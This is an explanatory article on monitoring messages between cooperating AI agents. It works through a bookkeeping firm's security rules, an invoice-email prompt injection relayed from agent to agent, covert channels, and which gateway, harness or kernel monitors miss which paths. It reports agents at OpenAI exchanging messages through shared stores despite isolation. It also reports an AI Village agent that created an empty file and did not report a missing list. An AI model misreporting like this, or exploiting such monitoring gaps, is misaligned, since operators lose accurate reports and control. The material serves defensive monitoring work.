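# Monitoring communication between AI agents for compliance with security policy

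## What is monitored when agents work together, and why watch the exchanges?

Monitoring communication between AI agents means checking what the agents send one another against rules their operator has set. Companies have long monitored traffic between ordinary programs, but those programs send messages that their programmers specified. An AI agent composes its own messages, mostly in plain language, and acts on the plain language it receives, which can include text from an outsider's email. A message can therefore come from the right sender, in the right format, and still carry an instruction that nobody at the company gave.

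### Agents, tool calls and messages

An agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts with its tools, observes the result and starts again. The model itself produces only text. The software around it, which the report calls the harness, turns that text into actions and the results back into text. One such action is a tool call, such as a structured request to search a mailbox or look up a customer's address. Because the search runs in ordinary software, an engineer can add a security check there.

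A message is text or data that one agent addresses to another. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that pass work, data or instructions to one another. Reid and colleagues count agents as part of one system if they can affect what each other does or knows, whether through a structured call, a sentence in plain language or a shared file system. An "exchange" is any of these interactions, and a "channel" is any route by which an exchange can take place, intended or not. Two running copies of the same agent count as two agents because each works from its own context, the text available to its model at that moment.

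Agents that work together are commonly arranged in one of two ways. In one, a coordinator hands out tasks to helpers and collects their results. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a non-profit's catalogue of threats, gives the example of a coordinator in software operations that assigns one helper to plan releases, another to watch performance and a third to undo releases that go wrong. In the other, the agents are peers and message one another directly, like buyers and sellers in a marketplace. A coordinator with four helpers needs four links, whereas five peers can form ten pairs and twenty peers can form 190. The coordinator is therefore a convenient place to monitor messages, but the record of where a request came from tends to be lost there, because the coordinator rewrites one helper's report before passing it to the next.

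In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted still rarely connected agents on purpose, apart from coding tools that start several agents in parallel. Agents that served different employees did interact through shared documents, calendars and code, but nobody had planned these exchanges.

### Five agents and four rules

Consider a firm that handles correspondence and bookkeeping for client companies. It runs a team of five agents. A coordinator hands out the work. A mail reader opens incoming mail and summarises it, a records agent looks things up in the customer files, a payments agent prepares and sends payments, and a writer drafts and sends letters to people outside. The firm has two clients and runs a separate copy of the team for each. Its security policy, meaning its rules on who may communicate with whom, what data may flow where and who may order what, is short:

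1. The mail rule: the mail reader may message only the coordinator.
2. The records rule: no customer record may reach an outsider.
3. The payment rule: no payment goes out without a human approval.
4. The separation rule: the two copies of the team must exchange nothing.

These rules require different evidence. Checking the mail rule requires only the sender and recipient of each message. The records rule concerns content, and it still applies if two agents reword a customer's details before they reach a letter. The payment rule depends on the order of events, because that specific payment must be approved before it is made. The separation rule covers more than messages, since it also forbids one team from leaving a file where the other will open it. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI communicated through a shared server even though they were meant to be isolated.

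The easiest way to apply such a policy is to write it into each agent's instructions, which is worth doing but gives weak protection. Reid and colleagues cite a test by Mireshghallah and co-workers in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information at a rate of roughly 40%, even with explicit privacy instructions in the prompt. Reid and colleagues trace part of the problem to training, because most models learn from conversations with a single user and have no reliable way to track which information belongs to whom. If the firm let one agent handle both clients' mail in a single context, the separation rule would depend on the agent's ability to do this.

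### What a monitor has to be

A monitor is a component outside the agents that observes events and checks them against the policy. An enforcement point is a place in the system where the monitor can stop an action before it takes effect, such as the software that passes the payments agent's orders to the bank.

The standard for such a component is more than fifty years old. In 1972 a panel working for the US Air Force studied how people with different security clearances could share a single computer. Earlier practice had been to put a barrier around the machine and clear everyone inside it to the highest level. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), addressed a threat that such a barrier does not stop: a malicious user with a valid account who writes programs to get at other people's data. An agent that an outsider controls is in much the same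 position, because it is already inside the system and holds valid credentials and permissions.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between every program and the data it requests. It must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough for people to examine completely and confirm that it works. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out complete mediation as a general design principle, under which every access to every object must be checked for authority. For a team of agents, this means that every action the policy covers passes through an enforcement point.

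The firm would struggle with all three requirements. A monitor that reads only the message queue misses the file that the mail reader saves to a shared folder, so it does not check every exchange. An instruction telling the payments agent to wait for approval is open to tampering, because the model that reads it also reads any text an attacker can get to it. The size requirement is the hardest to meet. Engineers can check a table of permitted senders and recipients in an afternoon, but the records rule may need a second language model to judge whether a letter reveals a customer's details, and nobody can examine a language model completely. No monitor that only watches events can enforce every rule, however well it is built.

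Anderson's panel also warned against adding security to a finished system, and it had little faith in testing security by trying to break in. Hired attackers reveal only the holes they find, and the panel observed that if they find none, the system's security remains unknown. Likewise, a firm that has attacked its own agents for a week without success still doesn't know whether they are secure.

Monitoring can serve three purposes, which products often don't distinguish clearly. Recording keeps a copy of the coordinator's order to the payments agent for an investigator to find next month. Detecting means comparing that order with the policy, or with the team's usual behaviour, and raising an alarm, possibly after the money has gone. Blocking holds the payment until the order has been judged. Reid and colleagues group their controls in a similar way. They treat a log of the whole chain of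 execution as a foundation for other controls, anomaly checks at each handoff as recovery, and a fresh check of authority before each privileged action as prevention.

Blocking is also more demanding than recording. A recorder can be slow and leave judgement for later, but a blocker has to decide within the time the work allows, and its false alarms stop legitimate actions. Blocking still depends on recording, at least for rules about history. The payment rule, for example, can't be enforced if nobody kept a record of the approval.

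### How an outsider's sentence becomes a trusted order

Suppose a stranger emails one of the clients an invoice in the name of a real supplier. The email contains text that the mail-reading agent wrongly treats as an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. The request then passes from agent to agent within the team.

| Exchange | What it contains | What a check on the sending agent finds |
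|---|---|---|
| Mail reader to coordinator | A supplier's invoice is due today, with new account details | The mail reader wrote only to the coordinator, as the mail rule requires |
| Coordinator to records agent | A query whether the client has this supplier; the answer is yes | A routine lookup inside the team |
| Coordinator to payments agent | An order to prepare the payment, with the supplier confirmed | The coordinator gives such orders every day |
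| Payments agent to human approver | A request to approve an invoice from a known supplier | The agent asked for approval, as the payment rule requires |

Every agent stayed within its permissions. The only problem with the payment was that the account number came from a stranger, and only the mail reader's inbox showed this. The request looked more legitimate after each handoff. At first it appeared to be a supplier's request. The lookup then confirmed the supplier's name but not the account number, and the payments agent received the request as an order from the agent that gives it all its orders.

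In the confused deputy problem, long known in computer security, a party without permission for an action gets another party, which has permission, to perform it. Reid and colleagues list it among the main authorisation failures in teams of agents, even where one organisation controls every agent. They say it happens because agents that receive a delegated task tend to assume that somebody upstream has approved it, and because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt. A year earlier, the same group made the general point in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025): "A collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents." Anderson (1972) expressed a similar worry in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, when the Air Force was linking separate computers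 into networks, that the apparently safe dealings between any two computers hid the danger of the whole network.

The limited evidence suggests that agents further down the line usually miss such problems. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. These errors were accidental, with no attacker trying to make them look plausible.

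A sceptic could argue that the firm needs only a strong check at the payments agent, with no view of the exchanges. This objection has considerable merit. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, because output from upstream does not prove that the action is authorised. For the payment rule, that check is the right place to start.

But the gate in the example opens when a person approves the request, and that person sees the same tidy summary as the payments agent. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers who face a stream of such requests come to over-trust the automated output, grow tired, and approve by reflex. OWASP's catalogue includes a scenario, not a reported case, in which a fraudulent transaction passes through several low-privilege agents and collects partial approvals until it has avoided manual verification. It would help the approver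 to know that the account number first appeared this morning in an email from outside, and only a system that has followed the exchanges can add that to the request.

The gate does even less for the other rules. Suppose the writer sends an outsider a letter that mentions an unpaid balance. The writer never queried the customer files. The records agent gave the figure to the coordinator, which put it in the writer's task description, so nothing in the writer's own activity shows that the number is part of a customer record. The separation rule is even harder to check by watching one agent alone, because opening a file in a shared folder looks the same whichever team put it there.

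### OWASP's category, and exchanges without messages

OWASP lists insecure inter-agent communication as number seven of the ten main risks for agent systems in its list published in December 2025. In the post announcing the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe the risk as spoofed messages that misdirect whole clusters of agents. In his slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) traces it to agents exchanging messages without encryption, without proof of who sent them, or without "semantic validation", a check on what the message means. An attacker can then alter a message, resend an old one or pose as one of the agents.

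There is less public evidence for this entry, number seven, than for some of the others. The announcement cites a named incident or exploit for six of the ten risks, including a Microsoft Copilot data leak and a coding agent that deleted a production database, but none for this one.

The entry also covers the invoice case only in part. If every agent in the firm signed its messages, the signatures would prove that the coordinator sent the payment order and that nobody changed it on the way, but the money would still go to the stranger. Of the missing safeguards on the slides, only semantic validation addresses this problem, and it is by far the hardest to build. Sotiropoulos also advises operators to watch for drift in behaviour, unexpected tool use and new communication partners. That would expose a mail reader that suddenly began writing to the payments agent, but the relayed invoice involves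 no new partner at any step. OWASP's threat catalogue also recommends logging all communication between agents along with their tool calls, which would at least preserve the path that the account number took.

Even a complete log of messages can miss an important exchange if it happens through a shared file. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event. One of them, running OpenAI's model o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name instead of reporting that the list was missing, and every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, while people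 repeatedly told them that there was nothing to find.

No attacker was involved, and the damage was more than eight hours of wasted time for each agent. But the mistake spread from agent to agent through the file, without any messages. Reid and colleagues think a readable record of changes to the shared files would have made the file look odd because it had no source.

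## What does it take to see every exchange between agents?

In the AI Village case, a mistake spread through an empty file, so reading every message between the four agents would not have revealed it. An operator who wants to observe every exchange needs to list the routes by which one agent can influence another and monitor each one. Some routes appear in a configuration file, while others exist only because two agents happen to run on the same computer.

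### Messages over A2A and MCP

The most visible exchanges follow a published protocol, an agreed format for requests and replies. The two relevant protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another.

Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol. Companies already use it in finance and supply chains, and Huawei has adopted it to let its phone assistant hand long tasks to agents inside individual apps. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, and MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) still list it for a connector released in November.

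*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes four basic objects in A2A. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier, a state and a history. A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is what the task produced. Progress reports and artifacts carry the task's identifier, so a monitor can connect them. But an agent may also answer a small request with a plain message without creating a task, and a monitor that follows only tasks would miss that answer.

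The card is also a channel, because its descriptions and example requests go into the context of the agent that receives it. A hostile card can therefore deliver a prompt injection before the two agents exchange any messages. A2A 1.0 specifies how to sign a card, which lets the receiving agent detect any alteration. In the second part of *A2A v1.0*, Ghumare (2026) warns that the receiving agent must still decide whether to delegate work to whoever holds the signing key.

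The version of MCP released on 28 July 2026 makes some monitoring easier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The headers of each request now include its method and tool, so software along the route can allow or refuse the call without opening the body. The bookkeeping firm could use this to refuse any call to its payment tool that does not come from the payments agent, if callers have to prove who they are. Checking the amount or the account number would still require reading the body.

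The same version removed sessions, so each request is now independent of the others. A tool server that needs to keep state between calls gives the model a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. A monitor that used to group calls by session identifier must now find the handle in the request body or use another identifier.

### Exchanges inside one program

Agents often run in the same program and need no protocol to communicate. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant at the cloud data company Eon. A root agent picks a specialist, hands over the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent, which passes them work through ordinary function calls. The root agent uses A2A to reach only three others, so monitoring A2A traffic on Eon's network would reveal only the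 exchanges with those three.

In this arrangement, the coordinator keeps the question and the partial results in its memory, and the next agent receives whatever the coordinator includes in its task description. In the bookkeeping firm, this is how an unpaid balance gets from the records agent to the writer. Engineers can list these hand-offs in advance because they wrote the code for them, but only a monitor inside the program can read their contents.

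Delegation to sub-agents is less predictable. A coordinator may start a helper in the middle of a task, give it part of the work and shut it down once it replies. The operator knows this can happen but not how many helpers there will be or what each will receive. Kovrr's *Single-Agent Monitoring Records Nodes, Not Edges* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells agent monitoring, advises limiting how many times a task may pass from agent to agent. Such a limit works even on a helper that exists for a few seconds, which can finish before any monitoring cycle observes it.

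### Shared stores

Any place that one agent can write to and another can read from is a channel, whatever its owner built it for. Kovrr's list of channels includes file systems, caches, ticket systems, wikis, internal databases and package repositories. Redwood Research reports that agents at OpenAI used a package repository as a message board in July 2026.

Kovrr's post says that an inventory of such stores takes little effort, but that almost nobody makes one because companies list their tools and not the resources behind them. The post gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible. The bookkeeping firm would probably remember the shared folder but might forget the drafts in a mailbox, the notes field in a customer's file, or the cache from which both copies of the team download software. Permissions can shorten the list. If the records agent can read customer files but not change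 them, it can't leave a note there.

A monitor can know that a store exists without knowing when agents use it, and the text of a command may not help. In *Tether*, a Google DeepMind paper, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out that a command that starts a script reveals little about which files the script will open. In their example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential inventory over it, then runs exactly the same upload command again, this time leaking the inventory.

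Tether, their system, runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats this as a data flow between them, which is sometimes wrong but avoids missing a real flow. It can't follow data in the same detail through a database or a background service, because the work happens in a process that it doesn't trace. It can only detect and block such interactions. A database shared by two agents is therefore harder to monitor than a shared folder.

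### Covert channels

An operator with enough patience can list most of the channels described so far. For what remains, the standard analysis is still Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data and be sure that the program passes nothing to its owner. Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage, such as a file that the program writes and its owner reads later.
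- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for the program's services, which the owner has to receive and which could have information encoded in it.
- Covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

Lampson rejected total isolation, under which a confined program may not call any other program, as impractical because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. His more workable rule lets a confined program call only programs that are also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system has to be one of the trusted programs, and it must block every possible leak.

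To block every leak, a system's designers have to know every channel that could carry one, because a channel nobody has thought of goes unmonitored. Lampson thought the number of channels was finite but did not expect a rigorous way to identify all of them in any system of even moderate complexity. He gave six examples, which covered the full range he had been able to think of.

Even a known covert channel is hard to close. A signal carried by the load on a computer is noisy, but if the sender can affect the load at all, it can repeat or encode the signal until the receiver gets it reliably. To remove the effect, the operating system would have to force the program's activity into a pattern the customer had chosen, for instance by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that storage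 and legitimate channels could be closed without much sacrifice, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit how much a covert channel can carry. How much this helps depends on the size of the data being protected. At one bit a minute, a megabyte of customer records would take about fifteen years to leak, but a ten-digit account number, which is only about 33 bits, would leak in just over half an hour.

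Lampson's legitimate channels are the more pressing problem for the bookkeeping firm, because the writer has to send letters to outsiders, and the wording of a letter can hide far more information than a bill can. Lampson's solution was to let the customer determine everything that enters such a channel. For letters, the firm's own software would fill in the blanks of a fixed template, so the firm would have little need for a language model to write them.

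### Where a monitor can stand

The three main places for a monitor are a gateway, the harness and the kernel. A gateway is a server on the network that the agents' requests pass through. The harness is the software around the model, and it can run checks before carrying out an action. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and every program must go through it to open a file, start a process or make a network connection.

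| Position | Content | Identity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Full text of the requests routed through it | Whatever credentials or headers the request carries | None beyond the request itself |
| Harness | Tool name and arguments | The agent and its session | The session and the current turn |
| Kernel | File paths and network addresses, but not the data | The process, but not the agent's session or tool | Which process started which |

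Recording in the harness captures the most detail, but the record then comes from the same software that the monitor is meant to check. A kernel monitor is independent of that software. It also records every other program on the computer, so someone has to work out which agent performed each file operation.

Kovrr's post adds another source, the logs of the systems that agents call. The bank's payment record includes every payment made through that bank and is independent of the firm's agents, but it contains nothing about the email that led to a payment. The post recommends comparing all these sources and paying most attention where they disagree. If the bank logs a payment that is missing from every agent's record, somebody should find out why.

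### Fifteen paths and eight placements

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, set out to measure how much of an agent's activity passes through a monitor in each position. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can turn into an action and eight placements for a control, then worked out what should happen on each path under each placement. An action counts as checked if its route crosses an enforcement point. It counts as prevented if something outside the policy stops it, such as a block on network traffic. Otherwise, it counts as bypassed.

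One of the eight placements has no control. Three use a gateway: a plain one for tools that agents reach over HTTP, one with a block on all other outgoing traffic, and one that also handles calls to tools on the same computer. Three put the control inside the agent's program, as the harness's own permission checks, as those checks plus a gateway, or as a separate rule engine. The last puts it in the kernel. The table gives the predicted outcomes. The three placements inside the program share a column because their predictions are identical.

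| Path | Plain gateway | Gateway with block and local tools | Inside the agent's program | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the program's memory | bypassed | bypassed | checked | bypassed |
| File or network operation by a tool's own code | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Command or script that the harness starts | bypassed | bypassed | checked | checked |
| Direct network connection | bypassed | prevented | bypassed | checked |
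| Connection through a local helper program | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Tool call over HTTP | checked | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call to a child process over its input and output | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool call over another local connection | bypassed | checked | checked | checked |
| Tool that itself calls another tool server | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
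| Delegation to a sub-agent | depends | depends | depends | checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or background service | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | depends |
| Process that keeps running after its call ends | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |
| Model output that takes effect without a tool call | bypassed | depends | bypassed | checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | depends | depends | bypassed | checked |
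| Request from a tool server back to the agent | bypassed | bypassed | bypassed | checked |

A plain gateway checks one path unconditionally, controls inside the program check five, and the kernel position checks 13. "Depends" means that how engineers have connected the parts determines whether a path is checked. Delegation, for example, counts as checked if the sub-agent shares its parent's controls or inherits their settings. Otherwise, it may not be checked.

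Five paths escape every placement below the kernel, so no combination of gateways and controls inside the program will check them: operations by a tool's own code, local helpers, scheduled jobs, lingering processes and requests from a tool server back to the agent. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining those placements adds detail about each action but not coverage. Their table shows this for a plain gateway added to the harness's own checks, where the count stays at five. The conclusion is slightly too general, because a gateway that blocks other traffic would also stop direct network connections, which the harness's checks miss.

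The July version of MCP may also have changed one of the five. A tool server that needs input from the user now indicates this in its reply to the agent's call, instead of sending its own request. The agent's program then repeats the original call with the answer attached. Both steps are now ordinary replies and requests, so a gateway that reads them should be able to check this exchange.

There is no proof that the list of 15 paths is complete, and Lampson's six examples had much the same limitation. The list came from discussion with two AI models, which proposed paths of their own and reviewed the other proposals. The paper also sorts several dozen existing products and research systems into the eight placements, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and only one system, ActPlane, enforced a policy in the kernel.

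### What the measured runs found

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the predictions with real controls, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as the gateway. They replayed a fixed script of 15 actions with no language model involved, so that every run was the same. A separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's. Before each run, they checked that the control refused a forbidden test action, because a control that hadn't finished starting up would otherwise have looked like one the agent had bypassed.

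Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or read credentials. Together, the harness's permission checks and a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which took effect without any policy decision.

The kernel-level run used ActPlane, which checked and allowed six actions and denied one, a new process that it killed at the start. All seven tool calls bypassed it, as did one network transmission of a type for which it had no hook, the code that intercepts one kind of operation. The prediction of 13 paths therefore describes what is possible from the kernel, and a real product covers only the operations for which its developers have written hooks. ActPlane also loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions that the researchers tried.

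ActPlane and the controls higher up miss mostly different actions. Between them, they checked 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody ran them together. Toyoda and colleagues recommend this kind of combination, with controls in the harness to interpret meaning and monitoring in the kernel to provide broad coverage.

However, the evidence behind the table is thin. The script tested only four of the 15 paths: operations by a tool's own code, direct network connections, tool calls over HTTP, and tool calls to a child process. The outcomes for the other 11, including delegation, come from analysis alone. "Checked" also means only that a control had the chance to make a decision, and that decision may have been wrong.

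The study also assumes a single agent. It argues that the analysis carries over to multiple agents because an operator can attach a control to each one, and because agents interact through network interfaces that the paths already cover. Buzz is a counterexample to the second point, since most of its agents never use the network to talk to each other. The first point is true, but a control on each agent is not enough to detect every exchange. If one agent writes a file and another reads it, a monitor that fully covers both agents can check and allow both actions, but the exchange goes unnoticed until something connects the write to the read.

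### The five agents, path by path

Suppose the bookkeeping firm runs all five agents in one program, with both copies of the team on the same server, and puts a plain gateway in front of the tools it reaches over HTTP. The payment tool is one of these, so the payments agent's order to the bank passes through the gateway, which is a good place to enforce the payment rule.

The mail rule is harder to enforce at the gateway because the mail reader passes its summary to the coordinator through a function call, which never reaches the gateway. If the mail reader began writing to the payments agent instead, the gateway would have no record of it. The firm needs a check in the harness for this rule, and the check has to cover any sub-agent that the mail reader starts.

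If the mail reader's own code saves an attachment in the shared folder, only a kernel monitor can check the operation. That monitor would record the file's name and the process that wrote it, but not that the file contained new account details from a stranger.

Scheduling creates a different gap. The payments agent might set up a job to make a payment tomorrow morning. Nothing below the kernel checks the job when the agent creates it, and the kernel may not either. But the payment still has to reach the bank, and it is often easier to guard the one place where an action takes effect than to watch every path that leads there. If the firm keeps the bank credentials only at the gateway, the job must go through the gateway tomorrow, and the approval check will apply then.

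The separation rule has no such place, because it forbids any exchange at all between the two teams. A kernel monitor could report that one team had opened a file the other had written, but covert channels, such as server load, would remain. Giving each team its own computers, mailboxes and caches would remove most of the channels, leaving the firm fewer to watch.

Even a well-placed monitor checks only the runs connected to it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of OpenAI's agent monitoring by one employee of the evaluation group METR and one of Redwood Research. One of the test's main aims was to estimate what share of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored.

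### Encryption and agents run by others

Encryption stops an outsider from reading or altering messages between agents, but it also stops a monitor that only copies network traffic from reading them. Such a monitor can still record which two computers communicated, when, and roughly how much they sent.

A gateway can read encrypted messages by acting as one end of the connection. The agent encrypts its request for the gateway, which decrypts it, checks it and opens a second encrypted connection to the destination. The drawback is that a single server then handles everybody's messages in readable form, which makes it a target for attackers. A control in the harness avoids that problem because it reads the message before encryption. A kernel monitor like the one Toyoda and colleagues describe cannot read the content in either case.

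Wherever a monitor is placed, it cannot see inside another organisation's agent, because A2A treats that agent as opaque. According to Ghumare, the caller gets a card, a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, but not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan.

Suppose the firm's coordinator asks a bank's agent to trace a missing payment. The firm can record its question, the progress reports and the answer. It can't tell which databases the bank's agent searched, or whether that agent passed the question to a third company. The bank can record those steps but knows nothing about the email that prompted the question. The firm has to check the request against the records rule before sending it, because it can't control any customer details in the request after that.

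The user's identity can also get lost between agents. Schifter found that A2A had no dedicated place to state which person was asking, so the remote agent would answer as if an anonymous service had sent the question. This mattered at Eon because people with different roles are allowed to see different data. Eon put the user's identity in the conversation identifier, which worked because the company controlled both agents. Version 1.0 of the protocol discourages clients from doing this unless they know how the remote agent will process the identifier.

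Provenance was lost in the same way. A remote agent would report that tasks had succeeded 41,203 times in a week without saying which tables the number came from or how recent they were, and the coordinator then stated the number as fact. Eon wrote a protocol extension that attaches the query, the sources and their age to each answer. This helps honest partners, but the remote agent fills in the details itself. A compromised agent could misreport its sources, and the receiving company would have no independent record to check them against.

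Failures at the other end can be just as hard to notice. Errors from Eon's remote agents sometimes arrived with no text, and the software dropped them before they reached the coordinator's model. The coordinator then answered using the information it already had. Eon now turns every such error into text so that the model at least receives it.

Requests for permission can also pass along a chain of organisations. If a remote agent needs a credential or an approval, it pauses the task and asks its caller, which may have to ask its own caller. Ghumare notes that every agent along the way can read a credential sent back through the chain, and that credentials should therefore travel by a separate route. This protects the credential but gives each operator another channel to monitor.

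## What must be recorded about each message, and can the record be trusted?

When the coordinator orders a payment, the monitor may have a second to judge the order, and an investigator may have to judge it again months later. Both can use only what the firm recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for agent audit logs, assesses harm over a sequence of actions, so its logs have to preserve how each step led to the next, which a plain list of messages doesn't do.

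### One record from the bookkeeping firm

The table shows how the firm could record the coordinator's order in the invoice case, where a stranger's email supplied a new account number. Message 1 is the mail reader's summary of that email, and message 3 is the records agent's reply that the client has this supplier.

| Field | Entry for message 4 | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Coordinator, client A's team | The mail rule, which limits who may message whom |
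| Recipient | Payments agent, client A's team | The mail rule again, and any check that the two teams stay apart |
| Content | "Prepare 4,800 euros, account ending 3381, supplier confirmed", with a fingerprint | The records rule, and any later check of the account number |
| Request | Job 2207, this morning's mail | Telling this order apart from others sent in the same minute |
| Caused by | Messages 1 and 3 | Tracing the account number back to the stranger |
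| Authority claimed | Standing permission to order drafts; no human approval yet | The payment rule |
| Verdict | Allowed as a draft, payment rule version 2 | Finding out whether the monitor missed the problem or somebody ignored its alarm |

A message's fingerprint is a hash, a short string that software computes from the text and that changes if anyone alters a single character. It can confirm that the message on file is the one the agent sent, but it can't show that two messages contain the same customer's details, because agents reword what they pass on.

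The "caused by" field matters most in this case. It links the order to message 1, whose record identifies the outside email, so the monitor could include that origin in the approval request.

A single missing field can make a check impossible to resolve, however much else the log contains. *Auditable Agents* (2026) therefore separately measures the share of relevant actions that appear in the record and the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a company requires prior approval for certain emails. One email's log entry has no reference to an approval and no identifier linking it to other logs, and the company has lost the approval server's log for the hour in question. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", because somebody may well have approved the email.

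### What an approval has to name

The authority field can easily contain an entry that doesn't prove approval. For another of Zhao's emails, the agent's chat window logged that a user had confirmed the message, but the separate server that issues approvals had none for it, so the email broke the company's policy. For an email that did comply, the approval listed the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the mail gateway computed the same hash on delivery.

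The bookkeeping firm's approvals should likewise name the amount and the account number, because an approval of "the supplier's invoice" would match a payment to any account.

Draft standards require less than this. Zhao examines a September 2026 draft on agent identity from a working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum fields for an audit record include the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet that minimum and show that the writer sent an email without showing to whom.

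### Which agent sent it

Suppose all ten agents in the firm's two teams use one key to log in to the payment tool. The tool's log then shows the same caller for every order, whether it came from the mail reader or the payments agent. So the firm can't use the tool to enforce a rule about which agents may order payments. If an attacker takes over one agent, the firm can't revoke that agent's access without cutting off the other nine.

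People sometimes also use an agent's account. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the account. The available records were not enough to determine which.

The remedy is to give each agent its own credential. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC03-BP01 Implement strong authentication for agent identities* recommends registering each agent under its own identity, which the operator can revoke within minutes. The US standards agency, NIST, is considering a similar approach. Its premise, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, is that companies should treat agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation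 under shared credentials. The proposal is at an early stage; in the spring, NIST (2026) was still asking companies how they use agents and which standards they follow.

A credential can also prove who wrote a particular message. The sender uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text is unchanged and that the holder of the private key signed it. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP01 Encrypt and sign inter-agent messages* explains that an encrypted connection protects a message only in transit, so somebody with access to a queue where the message waits could alter it unnoticed. A signature stays with the message, and the receiving agent's software should verify it before the agent acts.

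AWS recommends separate signing keys for each trust zone, a group of agents with similar roles and risks. This limits the damage if a key leaks, but a key shared by a whole zone identifies only the zone. The mail rule distinguishes between individual agents, so the firm needs a key for each agent. Separate keys still give limited protection if all five agents run in one program, because code in that program may be able to use any of the keys.

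### Which message came first

To fill in the "caused by" field, the firm has to know the order of events. Clock times don't show this reliably because agents run at the same time, often on computers whose clocks disagree, and messages can wait in queues.

In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport defined order without using clocks, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if one of these conditions holds:

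1. Both occurred in the same process, and *a* came first there.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
3. *a* → *c* and *c* → *b* for some other event *c*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a*, the two events are concurrent, and neither can have affected the other.

Suppose the mail reader runs on its own server, and the firm's agents send three messages: a list of suppliers' account details, a payment order and a summary of an emailed invoice.

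| Message | Time sent, by the sender's clock | Coordinator's own log |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier list, records agent to coordinator | 10:00:04 | Event 3: received |
| Payment order, coordinator to payments agent | 10:00:05 | Event 2: sent |
| Invoice summary, mail reader to coordinator | 10:00:07 | Event 1: received |

The mail reader's clock was five seconds fast, so the invoice summary seems to have arrived too late to be the source of the account number in the order. The supplier list sat in a queue until after the order had gone out. An investigator who sorts the messages by time would therefore wrongly conclude that the account number came from the supplier list.

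Lamport's definition gives the right answer. The mail reader sent the summary before the coordinator received it (condition 2), and the coordinator received it before sending the order (condition 1). Sending the summary therefore happened before sending the order (condition 3) and may have caused it. No such chain leads from the supplier list to the order. The investigator can work this out only if the firm logs when agents receive messages as well as when they send them.

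Lamport also gave a way to number events consistently with this ordering. Each process keeps a counter that goes up between events. When a message arrives, the receiving process raises its counter, if needed, above the number on the message. In the example, sending the summary could get number 1, receiving it 2 and sending the order 3. But sending the supplier list would also get number 1, although it had no influence on the order, so a lower number doesn't prove that an event influenced one with a higher number.

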